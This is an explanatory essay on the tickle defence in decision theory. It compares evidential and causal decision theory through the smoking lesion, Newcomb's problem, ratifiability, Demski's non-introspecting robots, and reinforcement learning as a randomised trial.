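David Lewis discussed the defence in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), one of the papers that established CDT. Lewis objected that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", but a smoker who has already noticed the craving gets no further news from choosing to smoke. Lewis conceded that such problems cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes knowing one's own mind. But a theory of choice should also guide people who lack that knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that EDT may guide them wrongly.

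Many motives come with no distinctive feeling, such as the taste for academic life in Nozick's example, where one gene causes both that taste and a disease. The philosopher Ellery Eells therefore looked for something that could play the tickle's role in every case. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), he tried to show that EDT gives the same advice as CDT, both in ordinary decisions and in the supposed counterexamples.

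Eells's central assumption concerns what he called symptomatic acts, meaning acts that indicate the presence of a common cause, as smoking indicates the lesion. It has two parts:

- The common cause leads a rational person to perform the symptomatic act by giving them beliefs and desires in the light of which a rational evaluation of the options ranks that act best.
- The agent believes that this is how the common cause works.

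So the lesion can influence a rational person's choice only through what they want and what they expect. If they know what they want and expect, they know everything about themselves through which the lesion could have influenced the choice. Eells called this knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires a metatickle. It plays the same role in the argument as the craving, but it doesn't have to feel like anything. The would-be graduate student knows how much they would enjoy research and how they rate their chances. If the gene acts only through such attitudes, the student learns nothing new about the disease by enrolling.

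Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, a critic of the defence, reduces it to three premises. A rational agent's choice depends only on their beliefs, desires and deliberation, and they know that it does. They are aware of those beliefs, desires and deliberations, or aware enough. And if they sometimes fail to do what they chose, these slips do not favour one act over the other in a way that depends on the hidden fact. With R for a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, the defence needs:

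P(lesion | smoke, R) = P(lesion | abstain, R)

The formula fails without the premise about slips, because the formula concerns what people actually do, while self-knowledge covers only their choices. If carriers who resolve to abstain often light up anyway, and non-carriers never do, then lighting up is evidence of the lesion even for someone who knows exactly what they wanted and decided.

In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober dropped the 1982 version's assumption that the common cause screens off its effects from each other, as the lesion does with smoking and cancer. They also defended the premise about slips by arguing that someone who thinks their act will match the hidden fact however they deliberate has no reason to consult a theory of rational choice, so EDT cannot be blamed for advising that person badly. This argument is convincing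 for someone whose deliberation makes no difference at all, but Armendt answers that slips can depend on the hidden fact to a much smaller degree and still make EDT give bad advice.

Eells also applied the argument to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor can forecast the choice, something must influence both, and it must influence a rational player's choice through their beliefs and desires. A player who knows their own beliefs and desires gets no further evidence about the forecast by choosing, so Eells's EDT agent takes both boxes.

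### Jeffrey's ratifiable choices

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) gave EDT its standard form, offered a version of the defence in 1981 that depends on when the agent has the self-knowledge. People often start deliberating without knowing what they will prefer, and at that stage they would learn something from their eventual act. But they act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation. By then they know what they prefer, so acting on that preference gives them almost no new evidence. Huttegger points out that this version does not need a common cause. It requires only that the agent's final state of mind contain all the evidence that the act would have supplied.

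Jeffrey turned the idea into a rule of choice. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once one supposes that one has decided on it. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's own summary of the rule, "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen", and restates it formally. Let a* be the decision to do a, and let V(b | a*) be the evidential value of doing b for someone certain of having decided on a. Then:

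a is ratifiable if V(a | a*) ≥ V(b | a*) for every alternative b

In the lesion example, suppose a person has paid no attention to their cravings, and that people nearly always do what they decide, with rare exceptions caused by accidents unrelated to the lesion. The decision is then evidence about whether the person has the lesion, and acting on it adds no further evidence. Someone who has decided to smoke has a 27.5% risk of cancer whether or not they go through with it, and someone who has decided to abstain has a 7.6% risk.

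| | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided to smoke | −17.5 | −27.5 |
| Having decided to abstain | +2.4 | −7.6 |

Plain EDT compares the values for people who do as they decided, −17.5 for smoking and −7.6 for abstaining, and recommends abstaining. Jeffrey's rule compares the values within each row, where the decision is fixed. Smoking is the better act for a person who has decided to smoke and also for one who has decided to abstain, so smoking is ratifiable and abstaining is not.

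Jeffrey's own example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners separately decide whether to confess. In Sobel's version, both serve four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. A prisoner who thinks the other will almost certainly make the same choice expects about one year for staying silent and four for confessing, so plain EDT recommends silence. But a prisoner who has decided to stay silent should expect the other to stay silent too, and could go free by confessing. A prisoner who has decided to confess should expect the other to confess, and would serve ten years instead of four by staying silent. Confessing is therefore the only ratifiable choice, and CDT also recommends it.

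The ratifiability rule is closely related to the tickle defence, but it uses the agent's decision where the tickle defence uses the craving. Sobel points out that Eells was defending EDT as it stood, for agents who know themselves well, whereas Jeffrey was changing the theory by replacing "do what has the highest value" with "make ratifiable decisions". Jeffrey's rule is less demanding, because the agent has to imagine having decided but needs no insight into their motives. Jeffrey also avoided mentioning causes, which he had always wanted to keep out of decision theory, although he now had to treat a decision as an event separate from the act that follows it.

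Jeffrey soon gave up the rule as an answer to Newcomb problems. By the time he was finishing the 1983 edition of his book, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had described prisoners whose slips between decision and act are correlated, so each prisoner's act is still evidence about the other's even after the decision. Joyce, in the biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, writes that many causal decision theorists nevertheless found the idea plausible and built it into their own theories.

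*Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) defines ratifiability more precisely. An act is ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected utility, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have on learning that they perform it. Applying this definition requires a causal judgement about which facts the agent cannot influence, which Jeffrey was trying to avoid. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act. Other problems have several ratifiable acts, or none. For example, there is none if a demon has predicted the agent's choice and attached a penalty to the predicted option, because each option looks worse than the other as soon as the agent settles on it.

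Wolfgang Schwarz recalls that in the early 1980s a popular proposal was to require causal decision theorists to choose only among ratifiable options. Armendt discusses a case that divides opinion on this. A reliable predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose option C, and the payoffs are:

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

An agent who settles on A should conclude that the forecast was "not C", which makes B look better, while one who settles on C should conclude that it was "C", which makes A look better. Only B is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best after the agent has settled on it. But an agent who begins 60% confident that the forecast was "C" gets causal expected utilities of 3.4 for A, 2.4 for B and 3.2 for C, so CDT recommends A. Eells and the philosopher William Harper think B is correct. Armendt thinks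 the agent should take A, because a ratifiable choice is merely one the agent would remain happy with, and that is no reason to pass up a higher expected utility. He adds that if the agent learns something while deliberating, they should use it, and that CDT allows this. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) reports that philosophers still disagree about whether one should always choose ratifiable acts.

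### Why Ahmed smokes but takes one box

Arif Ahmed, a committed evidentialist, uses the tickle defence in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) to protect EDT from the cases that most threaten it. One is the lesion problem, where forbidding smoking would be a serious fault in the theory. He argues that EDT does not forbid it, because the undesirable condition produces the tempting act only through the agent's beliefs and desires before the decision, and the agent knows enough about these to make the act irrelevant as evidence of the condition.

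Ahmed defends the first premise as the realistic reading of the story. Real influences on smoking, such as the effect of nicotine on the brain's reward system, work by changing what people want. The defence would not cover the much stranger case of a lesion that corrupted someone's reasoning about what to do without changing their desires.

Ahmed agrees with Eells up to this point, but he still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor may forecast the player's choice by tracking anything that leads to it, including how the player reasons from beliefs and desires. Every player knows that they want more money, but this does not tell them which way their deliberation will go, so their choice can still be evidence about the forecast. Ahmed says much the same about a prisoner's dilemma between two similar people. The tickle defence applies if they are alike only in their initial leanings,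 but they may also be alike in how they think or how they carry out decisions.

How much of the correlation self-knowledge must remove also depends on the stakes. In the lesion problem, an EDT agent abstains only if smoking goes with a risk more than 10 percentage points higher. The original gap was about 20 points, so the agent would smoke if self-knowledge removed a little over half of the correlation. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends one box if the gap is more than a tenth of a percentage point, and a player would need almost perfect self-knowledge to bring it below that. One can therefore consistently accept the defence for medical cases and reject it for Newcomb's problem, even if self-knowledge works in the same way in both.

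Having dealt with the medical cases, Ahmed can argue that EDT gives better advice wherever the two theories do disagree. In one of his examples, the agent must take one of two bets on the statement that the distant past was such that it would cause them to take Bet 2 now. Bet 1 wins $10 if the statement is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Nobody can change the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more whatever the past was like, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if the past determines everything people do, anyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1, because the statement is then false, and anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1, because it is then true. No craving or metatickle could screen off the act here, because the statement is about whatever causes the act, including the agent's reasoning. Ahmed concludes that the agent should take Bet 2, as EDT advises.

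### Price's free agent

Eells, Jeffrey and Ahmed start from a correlation between an act and a hidden fact, then look for knowledge that removes it. The philosopher Huw Price denies that the correlation exists for the person deciding. In *Agency and Probabilistic Causality* (1991), he argues that agents should work out conditional probabilities on the supposition that the act originates with them, as a free choice. From the agent's standpoint, nothing before the decision caused the act, so the act cannot be evidence of an earlier cause.

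On this view, the 27.5% figure describes people whom cravings had moved to smoke, so it was never the right one for a deliberating EDT agent. A person who treats smoking as a free act has no reason to associate it with the lesion, and uses 14% for both smoking and not smoking without needing to introspect. If they notice a craving, they use 33.6% for both. This restriction applies only to someone who is still deciding. An onlooker, or the same person a year later, may still take the smoking as a sign of the lesion.

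Glymour and Meek reach a similar result by letting people regard their own choices as interventions. Price goes further and explains causation itself from the agent's standpoint. Roughly, one event causes another if a free agent could use the first to bring about the second. The probabilities that guide an evidential agent then track causes by definition, so EDT and CDT agree regardless of how well the agent knows their own mind.

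Jeffrey came to doubt that a person who believes in the lesion can honestly regard their choice as free in this sense. In *Decision*, a later book chapter, he works through Fisher's hypothesis for a smoker who thinks that people with the bad version of a gene have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke, and people with the good version a 50% chance. On Jeffrey's scale, continuing scores 1.8 points below quitting while the smoker is unsure which version they have. If they found out which one they had, continuing would score higher than quitting, by 4.2 points with the bad version and by 4.96 with the good one. Jeffrey does not conclude from this that they should go on smoking. He writes that such a smoker is trying to discover how their mind "is already made up", so continuing and quitting are not really options for them, and quitting may be preferable only as a piece of news.

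Joyce rejects this conclusion. In work from 2007 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, he argues that people who regard themselves as free need not match their beliefs about what they will do to the earlier evidence. Their decision is itself evidence of what they will do, and it can outweigh the statistics. A smoker who knows that nine in ten carriers keep smoking can therefore still see the choice as their own to make.

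## Where the self-knowledge argument fails

The tickle defence removes all of the correlation between smoking and the lesion for someone who knows for certain whether they crave cigarettes. Most people's self-knowledge is less reliable. They mistake boredom for a craving, or fail to notice one they have.

### Misreading one's own craving

Suppose introspection works like a medical test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the person has the lesion. Of the 495 people in the earlier example who have a craving and smoke, 396 get the reading "craving". So do 29 of the 145 smokers who have no craving. Everyone who gets this reading falls into one of four groups:

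| Reading: "craving" | Have a craving | Have none | Total | Cancer risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 396 | 29 | 425 | 31.8% |
| Abstain | 44 | 261 | 305 | 10.5% |

The last column combines the cancer risks of people with a craving (33.6%) and people without one (6.6%):

P(cancer | "craving", smoke) = (396 × 0.336 + 29 × 0.066) / 425 = 31.8%

P(cancer | "craving", abstain) = (44 × 0.336 + 261 × 0.066) / 305 = 10.5%

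An EDT agent who reads "craving" scores smoking at 10 − 31.8 = −21.8 and abstaining at −10.5, so it abstains. The defence fails because people with a craving rarely abstain. Of the 305 abstainers who read "craving", 261 have no craving, so abstaining is good evidence that the reading was wrong.

The gap between the two risks is 21.3 points, slightly more than the 20 points for someone who has not introspected. Before introspecting, a person has a little over a one in four chance of having a craving. After the reading, the chance is 60%, so the act, as evidence, can shift it more. A little self-knowledge can therefore make the correlation stronger.

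With these stakes, EDT recommends abstaining whenever the gap is more than 10 points.

| Accuracy | Reading | Risk if they smoke | Risk if they abstain | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Craving | 31.8% | 10.5% | Abstaining |
| 80% | No craving | 19.0% | 6.8% | Abstaining |
| 95% | Craving | 33.2% | 18.6% | Abstaining |
| 95% | No craving | 10.7% | 6.6% | Smoking |
| 99% | Craving | 33.6% | 28.4% | Smoking |
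| 99% | No craving | 7.5% | 6.6% | Smoking |

EDT's recommendation changes at an accuracy of about 85% for people who read "no craving" and about 97.5% for people who read "craving". Between those accuracies, EDT recommends abstaining to people who think they want a cigarette and smoking to people who think they don't.

The required accuracy rises as the value of smoking falls relative to the harm of cancer. If smoking were worth only +1, someone who read "craving" would need to be correct about 99.8% of the time before EDT recommended smoking. If it were worth +0.1, they could be wrong at most about once in 6,300 readings. The value of smoking would then be a thousandth of the harm of cancer, the same ratio as between the two prizes in Newcomb's problem. CDT recommends smoking in all these cases, however unreliable the reading.

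These figures assume that people's behaviour depends on their actual craving, not on the craving they think they have. If people based their decisions only on their reading of the craving, two people with the same reading would be equally likely to smoke, whatever their actual cravings, and smoking would be no further evidence of the lesion. Misreading a desire is a problem for EDT only if the desire also affects behaviour in a way the person has missed.

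David Lewis objected that decision theory should also serve people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence what they do, or they may be unable to tell exactly how strong those beliefs and desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that CDT makes heavy demands too, since its users must identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship. He argues that finding out which theory gives better guidance requires comparing the best version of each, rather than how well each serves someone who cannot carry it out.

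Huttegger also borrows a point from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who found it unclear how anyone could act on beliefs they had no access to. People can have this access without being able to put a belief into words, since beliefs about one's own beliefs can be unconscious too. This makes the requirement of self-knowledge less strange, but it does not show that anyone's self-knowledge is 97.5% accurate. Comparing ideal versions of the theories is a fair way to judge them as theories, but it is less helpful for choosing a rule for an agent that will make mistakes about itself.

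### Robots that cannot see their own values

Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) describes agents that cannot introspect. Each agent has a belief module, which holds its beliefs about the world, including causal beliefs if it follows CDT. A separate decision module chooses an act using those beliefs and the agent's utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The belief module has no access to the utility function or to the decision module's workings, so the agent can learn what it values only by observing what it does.

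Demski then imagines a factory that has made equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, while the others value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. Each robot knows all of this but not its own type.

Suppose the robots follow EDT, with a small chance of acting at random. Those that aren't smoke-lovers never smoke on purpose. If the smoke-lovers didn't either, smoking would not be evidence of being a smoke-lover, and every robot would face a 50% risk. A smoke-lover would then score smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so it would smoke. But if all the smoke-lovers smoked, almost every smoker would be a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover would then score smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0, so it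 would abstain.

The population settles between these extremes. A commenter on the post calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the others. If random acts make the others smoke 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. Three in five smokers are then smoke-lovers, so smoking scores 10 − 60 = −50, the same as abstaining. Smoke-lovers would smoke under CDT, but here they give up nearly all their smoking to avoid evidence that they are on a list they cannot change.

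This repairs a flaw in the original problem, where it is hard to see how a lesion could make EDT agents smoke if they all decide not to. Here the hidden fact is part of the calculation. Demski adds that letting each robot choose a policy as soon as it is built would not help, since the robot is already as ignorant of its values as it can be.

Another commenter replied that the same design can make CDT look just as bad. In this version, the robots do not mind being destroyed. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy but then terribly ill, so it is worth +10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter is about to destroy and −90 to one that survives. The other robots value smoking at −100 either way, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot. The hunter will destroy every smoke-lover, so each of them would gain 10 by smoking.

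An EDT smoke-lover recognizes that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be one, and the hunter will get to it before the illness does. A CDT smoke-lover ignores what its choice reveals about its type. It considers itself equally likely to be either type, calculates the expected utility of smoking as 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains.

The commenter blamed an inconsistency in the design. When a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover, it still scores the outcome by a smoke-lover's values. If it used the other type's values for that possibility, both types would do the same calculation and make the same choice, so an agent's type could not be inferred from its choice.

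A further comment defended CDT with a story about a magic sword that helps good people do heroic deeds and gives evil people a terrible lifelong itch. Someone who thinks half the population is evil and cannot tell whether they themselves are good would be unwise to pick it up. A real person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of heroism and conclude that they were good, but the robots' design rules out that kind of evidence. On this view, CDT gives sensible advice to an agent that has been denied useful information.

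The commenter also tried to produce the same conflict without such an odd design. An agent can attempt a mission worth +100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. It thinks success and failure are equally likely, but it can first do a calculation that reduces its payoff by 10 and moves the chance of success to either 1% or 99%. Doing the calculation first has an expected value of 34.5. The commenter argued that an EDT agent would sometimes skip it. If the agent normally attempts the mission only after a result of 99%, then attempting it is evidence of a 99% chance of success, so EDT would value the attempt at 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. The answer was that EDT uses everything the agent knows, including the fact that it has not done the calculation. The commenter ended by treating the example as showing how badly designed an agent must be before the two theories differ.

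These replies weaken the case for CDT as a cure, but they do not rescue the tickle defence, which has nothing to work with in an agent that cannot see its own values. Demski concedes that this is a bad design, but considers it a realistic extrapolation of the AI systems of the time and a fair model of one kind of human ignorance. (For language models, researchers can measure how much self-knowledge there is.)

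### A lesion that affects how people decide

Knowing one's desires completely would not help if the lesion influenced choices other than through desires. Neal, for example, describes a lesion that influences which decision theory a person follows.

In Neal's story, everyone wants to smoke but wants much more to avoid cancer. Everyone once believed, wrongly, that smokers got more cancer and that smoking was not the cause. Some people smoked and others abstained. Researchers later discovered a real correlation, and a randomized trial showed that smoking did not cause the cancer. Interviewers found no difference between smokers and non-smokers in what they believed or wanted. The remaining explanation is that the lesion both causes cancer and inclines people to follow a rule such as CDT, which recommends smoking. No tickle comes before the decision, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining.

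Arif Ahmed argued that a lesion could not work by changing a person's decision rule. Carriers would smoke more than other people even if they had never heard of the lesion, but EDT and CDT give the same advice to people who don't know about the correlation, so he concluded that the lesion must act on something other than the rule. Neal accepts this for the usual version of the problem, but the argument does not apply to a population in which everybody knows about the correlation. Neal also finds the objection odd coming from Ahmed, who argues that a common cause can affect how people deliberate in the prisoner's dilemma.

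Eells had a different objection, that a rational person uses the correct rule because they are rational, so the common cause can affect what they believe and want but not how they choose. Khan (2023) quotes his reason in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. The agent expects whatever made them rational, such as training and genes, to have an "overwhelming" influence compared with the common cause.

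Neal answers that Eells's argument requires everyone involved to have settled on the right decision theory without error, not just to be sensible people trying to be rational. The dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can disagree about the right rule for decades, so at least one side must be wrong. Neal's reply is strong because, although Eells's assumption may hold for an ideal agent, an agent can try to be rational without knowing whether it has succeeded.

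Neal does not speculate about other ways EDT might recommend smoking here, but one possibility is to assume that people also know which decision rule they follow. Suppose that 80% of carriers and 20% of everyone else follow CDT and smoke, while the rest follow EDT and abstain. The cancer risks are again 27.5% for smokers and 7.6% for abstainers. But someone who already knows that they follow EDT has a 7.6% risk whatever they do, so EDT scores smoking at +2.4 and abstaining at −7.6, and recommends smoking. If every EDT follower reasoned like this, everyone would smoke and the correlation would disappear. Neal's case therefore works only if people cannot find out which rule they follow except by deciding.

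Neal thinks such people should smoke. If someone noticed that people who seemed rational to them got cancer more often than people who seemed irrational, it would be strange, and perhaps incoherent, for them to try to avoid cancer by doing what they considered irrational. Neal presents this as an intuition, and allows that a defender of EDT might prefer not to smoke. They would then have to explain why the near-universal judgement in favour of smoking holds only when the lesion works through desire.

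According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich raised a milder version of the same problem. Someone who knows their own beliefs and desires may still doubt that they choose by maximising expected value, so their choice remains evidence about the prediction. Eells responded in 1984 by revising the defence to follow deliberation from moment to moment.

### Deliberation that never finishes

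Eells's defence, in a passage that Sobel quotes, requires a decision maker who "monitors" their own deliberation, but it leaves open what happens while they do so. Their beliefs change as they think, because a growing inclination towards one act is evidence. In Newcomb's problem, someone who notices that they are leaning towards taking one box has more reason to expect the million to be there. This may change how the acts compare, which may then change the inclination.

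Brian Skyrms modelled this loop in 1982, and Huttegger sets out the model in detail. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to ending up with both boxes, and let M be the fact that the million is in the opaque box. Let g be the difference that the choice makes to the agent's expectation of finding it:

g = P(M | one box) − P(M | both boxes)

With the usual prizes, the evidential values of the acts differ by:

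V(both) − V(one) = 1,000 − 1,000,000 × g

The agent's inclination moves towards whichever act currently has the higher value, so p rises when g is below 0.001 and falls when g is above it. If g never changed, an agent facing a reliable predictor would almost always end up taking one box. According to the tickle defence, g should shrink as the agent learns about their own attitudes. Skyrms modelled this by assuming that g depends on p and falls smoothly to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so an agent who has nearly decided learns almost nothing from acting, as in Jeffrey's version of the defence.

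Suppose, for example, that g = 3.2 × p × (1 − p). When the agent is evenly split, g is 0.8, as it would be with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. One box then looks better by $799,000, so p falls. g shrinks with it, and when p reaches about 0.03%, g is exactly 0.001 and the two acts have equal value. If p fell any further, both boxes would look better and p would rise again. The agent therefore settles at 99.97% confidence that it will take one box, and Skyrms describes such an agent as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

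A second balance point, at 99.97% confidence in taking both boxes, is unstable. An agent who starts above it becomes certain of taking both, and one who starts below it falls to the state of indecision. The exact figures depend on the formula for g, but the pattern follows from Skyrms's general assumptions.

EDT arguably permits either act in the state of indecision, since the two have equal value. CDT forbids taking only one box, so the theories still disagree. Skyrms reached this result while agreeing with Eells and Jeffrey that self-knowledge eventually removes the correlation. He thought they were wrong to assume that deliberation would get that far.

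Eells answered in 1984 by giving the agent an urgency to decide, which makes it avoid indecision as time runs out. He argued that the agent would then take both boxes. Huttegger objects that EDT evaluates acts by the agent's preferences, and a tendency to hurry or procrastinate is not a preference among outcomes. Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would push the agent towards taking two boxes instead of one.

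### A correlation that fades with thought

Huttegger's own solution keeps Skyrms's rule that inclination follows value, but assumes that the correlation fades as deliberation goes on, however certain the agent is, rather than vanishing as the agent becomes certain what they will do. The two conditional probabilities, P(M | one box) and P(M | both boxes), are variables in their own right. They move towards each other as the agent learns about their own attitudes, and stay equal once they meet.

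Suppose again that g starts at 0.8 and halves at each stage of deliberation. At first the agent leans more and more towards one box. After nine halvings, g is about 0.0016 and taking one box still looks better. After the tenth, g is about 0.0008 and taking both boxes is better by roughly $220. The agent then starts to lean towards both boxes, and p, the probability of taking both, rises towards 1. In the end the choice is no evidence about the million, and taking both boxes is better by the full $1,000. Huttegger shows that this happens from almost any starting point and for a wide range of rules about how the correlation fades.

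As in Skyrms's model, the agent reaches a point where the two acts have equal value, but does not stop there. Huttegger asks why a thoughtful agent would stop, since the choice is still evidence about the boxes and further reflection may reveal more. If the agent learned even slightly more about their own attitudes at Skyrms's stopping point, taking both boxes would become the better choice.

Huttegger's assumption is closer to what Eells had in mind, because people can understand their motives well without having made up their minds. But it already assumes the conclusion that self-knowledge will remove the correlation. The model shows that deliberation need not stall if reflection keeps supplying the necessary information, but whether reflection does this depends on the agent.

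Even when reflection removes the correlation completely, EDT and CDT may still disagree in other problems. Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus, in which Tereza learns that Death, who reliably predicts people's movements, has an appointment with her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or pay to flee to Aleppo, and she will survive only if Death is in the city she didn't choose. Survival is worth 10 and the journey costs 1.

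| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Under EDT without deliberation, Tereza should stay, since Death will probably find her either way and staying saves the fare. Under CDT, she cannot settle on either city, because leaning towards one is evidence that Death will be there. In James Joyce's version of CDT, which allows for deliberation, she flees with a probability slightly below one half.

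The evidential values of her two options differ by:

V(stay) − V(flee) = 10 × [P(Aleppo | stay) + P(Aleppo | flee)] − 9

In Newcomb's problem, the comparison depends on the difference between two conditional probabilities, and reflection removes that difference, but in Tereza's case the comparison depends on their sum. Khan considers it most plausible that the two probabilities move towards their average, which leaves the sum unchanged. If Death is right 99% of the time in either city, the sum is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, and staying is better by 1 at every stage, so Tereza becomes certain to stay. With a sum below 0.9, she would become certain to flee. To reach Joyce's answer, her deliberation would have to follow a different and very specific path, so Khan concludes that the tickle approach needs more work before it can fully reconcile the two theories.

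Huttegger does not claim that reflection always removes the correlation. Deliberation can repeat itself without producing new information. The predictor may also know more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent can discover by thinking. The correlation then shrinks only partially, and EDT may still recommend one box. For EDT to recommend two boxes, g only has to fall below 0.001 and stay there. Whether that happens depends on how quickly and how completely the agent's self-knowledge improves.

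Huttegger says that someone acts "with integrity" if their choice rests purely on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they regard as correct. The reconciliation in Newcomb's problem holds for agents who believe this of themselves. Someone who thinks that hidden factors also influence their choices has to see themselves partly as an outside observer would, and can still learn something from their own act. Switching to CDT would not restore their integrity, because they would take both boxes without believing that only their own reasons had led them to. Huttegger suggests that they might be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

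## Why learning from one's own trials usually removes the correlation

The tickle defence requires an agent to know what moves it to act. An agent that learns by trial and error often needs less self-knowledge, because it can choose by flipping a coin and then know that the lesion did not influence its choice.

Imagine an agent that lives many lives in the lesion world. Each life begins with a 20% chance of having the lesion, which the agent cannot see. The agent tosses a coin, smokes or abstains accordingly, and finds out whether it gets cancer. Smoking is worth +10 and cancer −100, as before. For each act, the agent keeps an estimate Q of how good the act is. After each life, it moves the estimate for the act it took a little way towards the reward r it received:

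new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1/n on the nth trial of an act, Q is the average reward so far.

The coin toss does not depend on the lesion, so the agent gets cancer in about 14% of its lives whichever act it takes, as the population did when a government chose for everyone. Its average reward is about −4 for smoking and −14 for abstaining, the same scores as under CDT, so it learns to smoke. The agent has no concept of a lesion or a cause. It only averages the rewards that followed each act, and those averages are right because a coin toss chose the acts.

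The agent needs a fair number of trials, because cancer is rare and loses the agent many points. After 100 lives with each act, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 5 points, half the true difference of 10. After 1,000 lives with each, it is about 1.6 points.

### Exploration as a randomised trial

An agent explores when it tries acts that do not currently look best. If it chooses by flipping a coin, it is running a randomised trial in which it is the only subject.

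Most learning agents choose at random only some of the time. A common rule, ε-greedy, is to pick a random act with a small probability ε and otherwise take the act with the highest Q. The agent's non-random choices are still independent of the lesion, because they depend on estimates formed in earlier lives, which the lesion in the present life did not influence. The random choices keep the agent trying both acts. An agent that got cancer the first time it smoked would start with an estimate of −90 for smoking, and without random choices it might never smoke again.

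The method can fail if the lesion still influences the choice. Suppose the coin decides in half of the agent's lives and an urge decides in the other half, when carriers smoke 80% of the time and non-carriers 20%. If the agent pools all its lives, it finds a cancer risk of 19.3% after smoking and 10.3% after abstaining. This 9-point gap is just small enough that the agent keeps smoking. If the coin decided in only a quarter of its lives, the risks would be 22.9% and 8.9%, and the agent would learn to abstain. An agent that used only the lives in which the coin decided would find a risk of 14% for both acts.

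MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe the same contrast as a difference in the data that each decision theory needs. One can get the probabilities for EDT by watching similar agents face the problem and recording what they do and how they fare. To get those for CDT, one must assign acts to such agents at random, and the assignment must come from outside the system so that no one predicting the agents' behaviour could have foreseen it.

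### What the learner has to see

Random choice is sufficient to remove the correlation, but it is not necessary. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, prove a more general result. Let x be what the learner observes, and suppose it includes every direct cause of the act A. Then:

P(Y | x, do(A)) = P(Y | x, A)

In a causal graph, the probability of any complete set of values is a product of one factor per variable, and the factor for the act is P(A | causes of A). Intervening on the act deletes this factor. Conditioning on the act keeps it, but once x has fixed the causes, the factor is the same number in all the remaining cases, so it cancels when we divide by their total probability. This proves that intervening and conditioning give the same probability.

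The learner does not need to see the causes of the outcome. The agent with the coin knows everything that made it smoke, even though it knows nothing about the lesion. This generalizes the tickle defence by counting whatever the choice depended on as the "tickle".

Schulte and Poupart illustrate the result with an athlete and a coach. The athlete is healthy half the time and close to the goal half the time, and the goalkeeper is healthy half the time. These three conditions are independent. The athlete shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot goes in only if the athlete is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is not healthy.

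The athlete knows whether they are healthy. When they are healthy and close to the goal, half of their shots go in, whether they choose to shoot or are ordered to. The coach sees where the athlete stands but not whether they are injured. In the coach's records, half of the shots from close range go in, because the athlete took them only when healthy. If the coach orders a shot every time the athlete is close, the athlete will be injured for half of those shots and miss them, so only a quarter will go in.

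| | Chance of scoring when the player chooses to shoot | Chance of scoring when ordered to shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete, who knows they are healthy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coach, who cannot see the player's health | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The athlete never shoots when injured, however, so they have no data on what would happen if they did. The formula applies only to acts the learner sometimes takes in the given situation, which is another reason to explore.

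An agent that learns online acts on the same observations it learns from. Schulte and Poupart call this observation-equivalence, and they argue that it makes conditional and interventional probabilities coincide for online learners in general. Observation-equivalence still holds if the agent stores its old trials and learns from them later, after its habits have changed. It can also hold for a record of someone else's choices if nothing relevant is hidden. For example, the Go program AlphaGo first learned from the games of human masters, and both players in Go can see the whole board.

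The result covers what will happen if the agent acts differently, but not every question about what would have happened. Suppose a healthy player near the goal passes instead of shooting, and the team scores a moment later. The goalkeeper must have been injured, so a shot would certainly have gone in. Based only on the player's past shots, the chance of scoring would have been one in two. To combine that record with the evidence from the later goal, the player needs a causal model.

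### Can a program be hidden from itself?

The argument assumes that an agent is, in Schulte and Poupart's phrase, "transparent to itself". People often are not. Bareinboim describes a gambler whose choice of machine depends on how drunk he is, although he does not take this into account. Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program has a defined set of inputs, and these are the only possible causes of its outputs. A learning procedure with access to the program therefore has access to everything that could have influenced its choices.

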